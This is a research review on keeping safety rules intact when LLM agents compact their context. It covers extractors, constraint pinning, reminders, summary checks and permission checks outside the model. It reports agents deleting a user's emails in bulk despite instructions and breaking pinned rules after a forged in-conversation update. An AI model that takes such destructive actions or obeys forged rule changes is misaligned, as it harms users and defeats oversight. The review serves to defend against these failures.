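Wang and colleagues tested a way to find instructions that should outlast the current task. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for such instructions as it arrives. The criterion in its prompt is whether the instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If so, the model adds it to a list as a single sentence, unless the list already contains it. At compaction, the software appends the list to the summary.

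| History | Constraints in the summary | Constraints in the list | Compliance without the list | Compliance with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Compliance here was measured with two-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would give 50%. The questions came right after the list, and compliance could be lower after several more hours of work.

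The extra processing is fast. It took at most 12.93 seconds per 100,000 tokens, for chats that averaged 257 user messages, and 0.03 seconds for research histories with only one user message.

The extractor does worst on limits on what the agent may do, where mistakes are likely to matter most. It caught 88.2% of these limits, compared with 97.1% of preferences, such as using metric units. In the chat histories, it missed about one in six limits. The prompt also tells the model to leave out any instruction it is unsure about. This keeps the list short, but including uncertain instructions would be better for safety rules, because wrongly dropping a rule is more dangerous than wrongly keeping one.

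The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would also miss a company policy that the agent opened as a file.

### A separate policy for each type of item

Zerhoudi and colleagues have software sort everything in the agent's instructions into the five types described earlier, then shorten each type differently. It must keep constraints intact, and it may reword a procedure only if the agent would still do the same thing. It can also reword beliefs, though their meaning should stay close to the original. It can merge or summarize preferences and delete records of past events.

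In practice, the method copies constraints and procedures word for word and shortens the rest. The minimum safe budget is the combined length of the constraints and procedures. If a 1,000-token set of instructions contains 120 tokens of constraints and 280 tokens of procedures, the minimum safe budget is 400 tokens. Cutting the instructions to 500 tokens leaves 100 for everything else, and cutting them to 250 would break the policy.

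When Zerhoudi and colleagues shortened 20 real sets of instructions by half, the method kept all the constraints, while the best language-model summarizer kept 53%. At a quarter of the original length the figures were 95% and 39%, and at a tenth they were 80% and 24%. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because it counts only what the sorting software labeled as constraints, which the method copies automatically. If the software mislabels a constraint as a preference, dropping it doesn't lower the score.

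The test on 200 medical scenarios, described earlier, didn't have this problem. The method kept the safety information in 95.5% of them, compared with 81% for Claude Sonnet's summaries, and the agent made the right decision in 97.0%, compared with 92.5% for the summaries. All nine failures to keep the information came from sorting errors. But keeping just the beginning of the text did about as well, with 93.5% and 98.0% respectively, perhaps because the important warnings tended to come early.

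Keeping the rules leaves less space for other information. At half length, the method kept about half of the beliefs and preferences, while three simpler methods kept between 63% and 78%. In simulated airline customer service, agents using the method completed 26.5% of tasks, compared with 34.2% for agents that had the full policy, although this difference could be due to chance.

### What to do when the rules don't fit

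If the constraints and procedures are longer than the budget, the software has to leave something out, and it should report the omission. Zerhoudi and colleagues added a check that records the key words of each constraint, such as "never" and the forbidden action, and looks for them after compaction. If they are missing, the software restores the original wording if there is room and otherwise reports that the result is unsafe.

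The check mattered most in the 1.4% of configurations where constraints and procedures made up more than 40% of the text. With the check, the method kept every constraint in 72% of these configurations and reported a failure in the other 28%. Without it, the method appeared to keep everything but lost an average of 57% of the constraints.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, tested a similar check on 48 cases where space was tight. Before each call to the model, the software checked whether all the rules that applied to the task would fit. Pinning without this check let the agent continue with rules missing in 25 cases, while adding the check made it stop in all 25. Pinning every rule, whether or not it applied to the task, made the agent stop in all 48 cases, including 23 where the applicable rules would have fit.

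An agent that stops is safer than one that continues without its rules, but someone then has to step in. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead tested splitting the instructions by topic and copying each rule into every part it applies to. No part was missing a rule it needed in any of the 200 configurations. Without copying, 40% of configurations had at least one part missing a rule it needed. Copying added 14.5% to the length on average. Most configurations needed no extra text, but the worst more than tripled in length.

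### Rules worded as facts

Sorting by type fails if the software doesn't recognize a rule, and it can easily mistake a warning such as "The patient is allergic to penicillin" for a belief. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore also tried a counterfactual test, which asks what would become unsafe if the item were missing. For an item i, the score is

max over actions a of [P(unsafe | a, without i) − P(unsafe | a, with i)].

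Suppose that when a doctor asks for an antibiotic, the agent's answer is dangerous 60% of the time without the allergy note and 1% of the time with it. The note then scores at least 0.59. In practice, the software estimates the score with one call to a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, instead of measuring these probabilities, and it treats anything that scores above 0.5 as a constraint.

Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in four ways each: as a command, a plain statement, a conditional and a passive sentence. When they asked GPT-5.4-mini only what type of item each one was, it recognized 62% of the plain statements and all of the others. With the counterfactual test, it recognized 90% of the plain statements and 90% to 96% of each of the other forms. The test also increased the time per item from 0.67 to 0.88 seconds.

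The better method therefore depends on how people word their rules. In drug labels, where about half the safety sentences are plain statements, these rates imply that the ordinary method would miss 19% of the rules and the counterfactual test 8%. The two methods perform equally well when about 18% of the rules are plain statements. For a coding agent whose rules are nearly all commands, the ordinary method is slightly better.

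### Reminders during the work

A pinned rule is put back in the context after compaction, but it may lose influence as more text accumulates after it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* proposes restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. The abstract states that this restores compliance, but the experiments did not test it.

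The intervals also look too long. They mark roughly the point at which the models followed a ban on bullet points only half the time, so an agent could be breaking the rule in almost half its replies before the reminder arrived. With descriptions of 20 extra tools added, Qwen followed the ban in 10% of trials at turn 5, two turns before its first reminder would be due.

The closest thing to a test is Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, where a single reminder after compaction more than halved the number of sessions with deletions. More frequent reminders might do better and would use little context. Repeating a 47-token rule every 5 turns adds fewer than 1,000 tokens over 100 turns.

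### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Another approach is to test the summary before the agent depends on it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent continue from its full history while a separate process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken about two more steps when browsing the web, or about four when coding. A language model then checks whether the summary supports the same plan as those steps and contains the facts and constraints they relied on. If it doesn't, the software repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

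In ordinary compaction, the agent waits for the summary and then accepts it unchecked. Slipstream raised the share of completed tasks by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction and reduced the time taken by 11% to 40%. Without Slipstream's check, the agent was still faster but completed about as many tasks as with ordinary compaction, so the check was responsible for the higher completion rate.

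Chen and colleagues measured task success, not whether safety rules survived. Slipstream's check can catch a missing rule only if the rule matters during the few steps it examines. A rule needed once in 2,000 steps would come up in a four-step window about 0.2% of the time. Slipstream therefore protects the current task well, but rules that rarely apply need a check against a list, like the one Zerhoudi and colleagues used.

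### Someone has to choose the rules

A check against a list depends on how good the list is, and someone has to decide in advance what to include. Software can do much of this work. Judged against a human annotator's labels, GPT-5.4-mini found 88% of the constraints in a sample of agent instructions, and 77% of the items it flagged were constraints. At those rates, if 123 of 1,000 items were constraints, it would pin about 141 items, 32 of them unnecessarily, and miss 15 constraints.

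Developers could accept more unnecessary items on the list to miss fewer rules, or ask a person to review it once. A reviewer can easily remove an item that doesn't belong, but finding the 15 missing constraints means reading the other 859 items.

The counterfactual test also requires judgment, because it covers only the actions and harms that the model generates. The trading agent's note that it already owned 52 million tokens would score highly only if the model generated a case in which the agent confused old tokens with new ones.

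### Lists that grow and go stale

Pinned lists also tend to grow. Moderate growth seems harmless, since agents in Chen's tests never broke the relevant rule even when it was pinned among 15 others. For longer lists, the software can pin only the rules that apply to the current task and stop if those don't fit. But it may misjudge what the task involves and leave out a rule the agent needs. For example, an assistant that starts by summarizing messages may end up deleting some without the rule about deletion in memory.

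Outdated rules are harder to handle. Wang and colleagues describe how their extractor adds rules to its list, but not how it removes them. Outdated permissions are the main danger. For example, one of the 15 constraints in their tests was an instruction to make changes without asking for confirmation. If the user later told the agent to wait for approval, the list would contain both instructions.

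Dating each rule, showing the list to the user, and letting permissions expire sooner than prohibitions would help. The software also needs a way to check who is allowed to change a rule. In Chen's tests, a forged update in the conversation led agents to break a pinned rule in 17% of sessions, so real updates should arrive through a separate channel. None of these experiments had a user actually change a rule partway through, so they provide no evidence on how well these measures would work.

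### Rules the agent can see and still break

All these methods put the rule in the model's context, but the model may still break it, as it sometimes did in the inbox experiment even after a reminder. For actions that could do serious harm, developers can add a permission check outside the model. For example, the email software could block every deletion until the user presses a button. The check works whether the agent has forgotten the instruction, failed to follow it or never received it.

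Santos-Grueiro recommends storing each rule as a structured record of who may do what, to which object and under which conditions, so that an ordinary program can check each proposed action against it. This suits a $100 spending limit. It helps much less with a rule about giving careful medical advice, because the harm there comes from what the agent writes rather than from a tool it calls.

A permission check also has to cover every route to the same result. Summer Yue's agent deleted messages by running commands in bulk, so a check on a single "delete email" button might not have stopped it. A per-purchase spending limit wouldn't prevent two $75 purchases that together exceed it.

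Even a correct check can fail if the agent gives it the wrong information. For example, a program may enforce the rule that the agent can delete release files only after a verification has succeeded. If the agent passes it the result for a different project, the program may approve the deletion. Santos-Grueiro calls this misbinding, where a rule keeps its wording but is applied to the wrong thing. Using a fixed identifier for each project, instead of phrases like "this project", makes the mistake less likely.

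Permission checks are worth having even when agents seem to behave well without them. In 90 of Santos-Grueiro's runs with five models, no agent proposed a forbidden action, even though the policy was missing or damaged in 20 of them. But the tool descriptions contained hints about the policy in every run, so the result doesn't show that the agents would have been as careful without those hints. It does suggest putting a short warning in the description of any dangerous tool, which takes little effort.

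### Considerations that nobody pinned

Chen's method requires a quotable rule, so it doesn't cover a consideration that the user only implied. A full archive of the conversation preserves the remarks that implied it, but the agent still has to find them, and Chen and colleagues note that searches can be unreliable when the stored passages are noisy or similar.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested a way to improve these searches. They mixed 33 passages from a shop's policy with 1,000 unrelated documents and wrote 50 questions, each with about 12 applicable rules. An ordinary similarity search put 67% of the applicable rules among its first 20 results. When the software returned the applicable rules first, then ranked everything else by similarity, the figure was 96%. This method requires someone to label the rules and their topics, so finding an unlabeled casual remark would still depend on the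 ordinary search.

An archive is no use for a fact that was never stored in it. Suppose the user's inbox contains the only copy of a contract and the user has never mentioned this. The assistant has nothing to pin, extract or retrieve, and a permission check will approve deleting the contract once the user agrees to a general tidy-up. The contract is safe only if the deletion is reversible, as it was in Wang and colleagues' simulated mailbox, where the delete tool moved messages to the trash.
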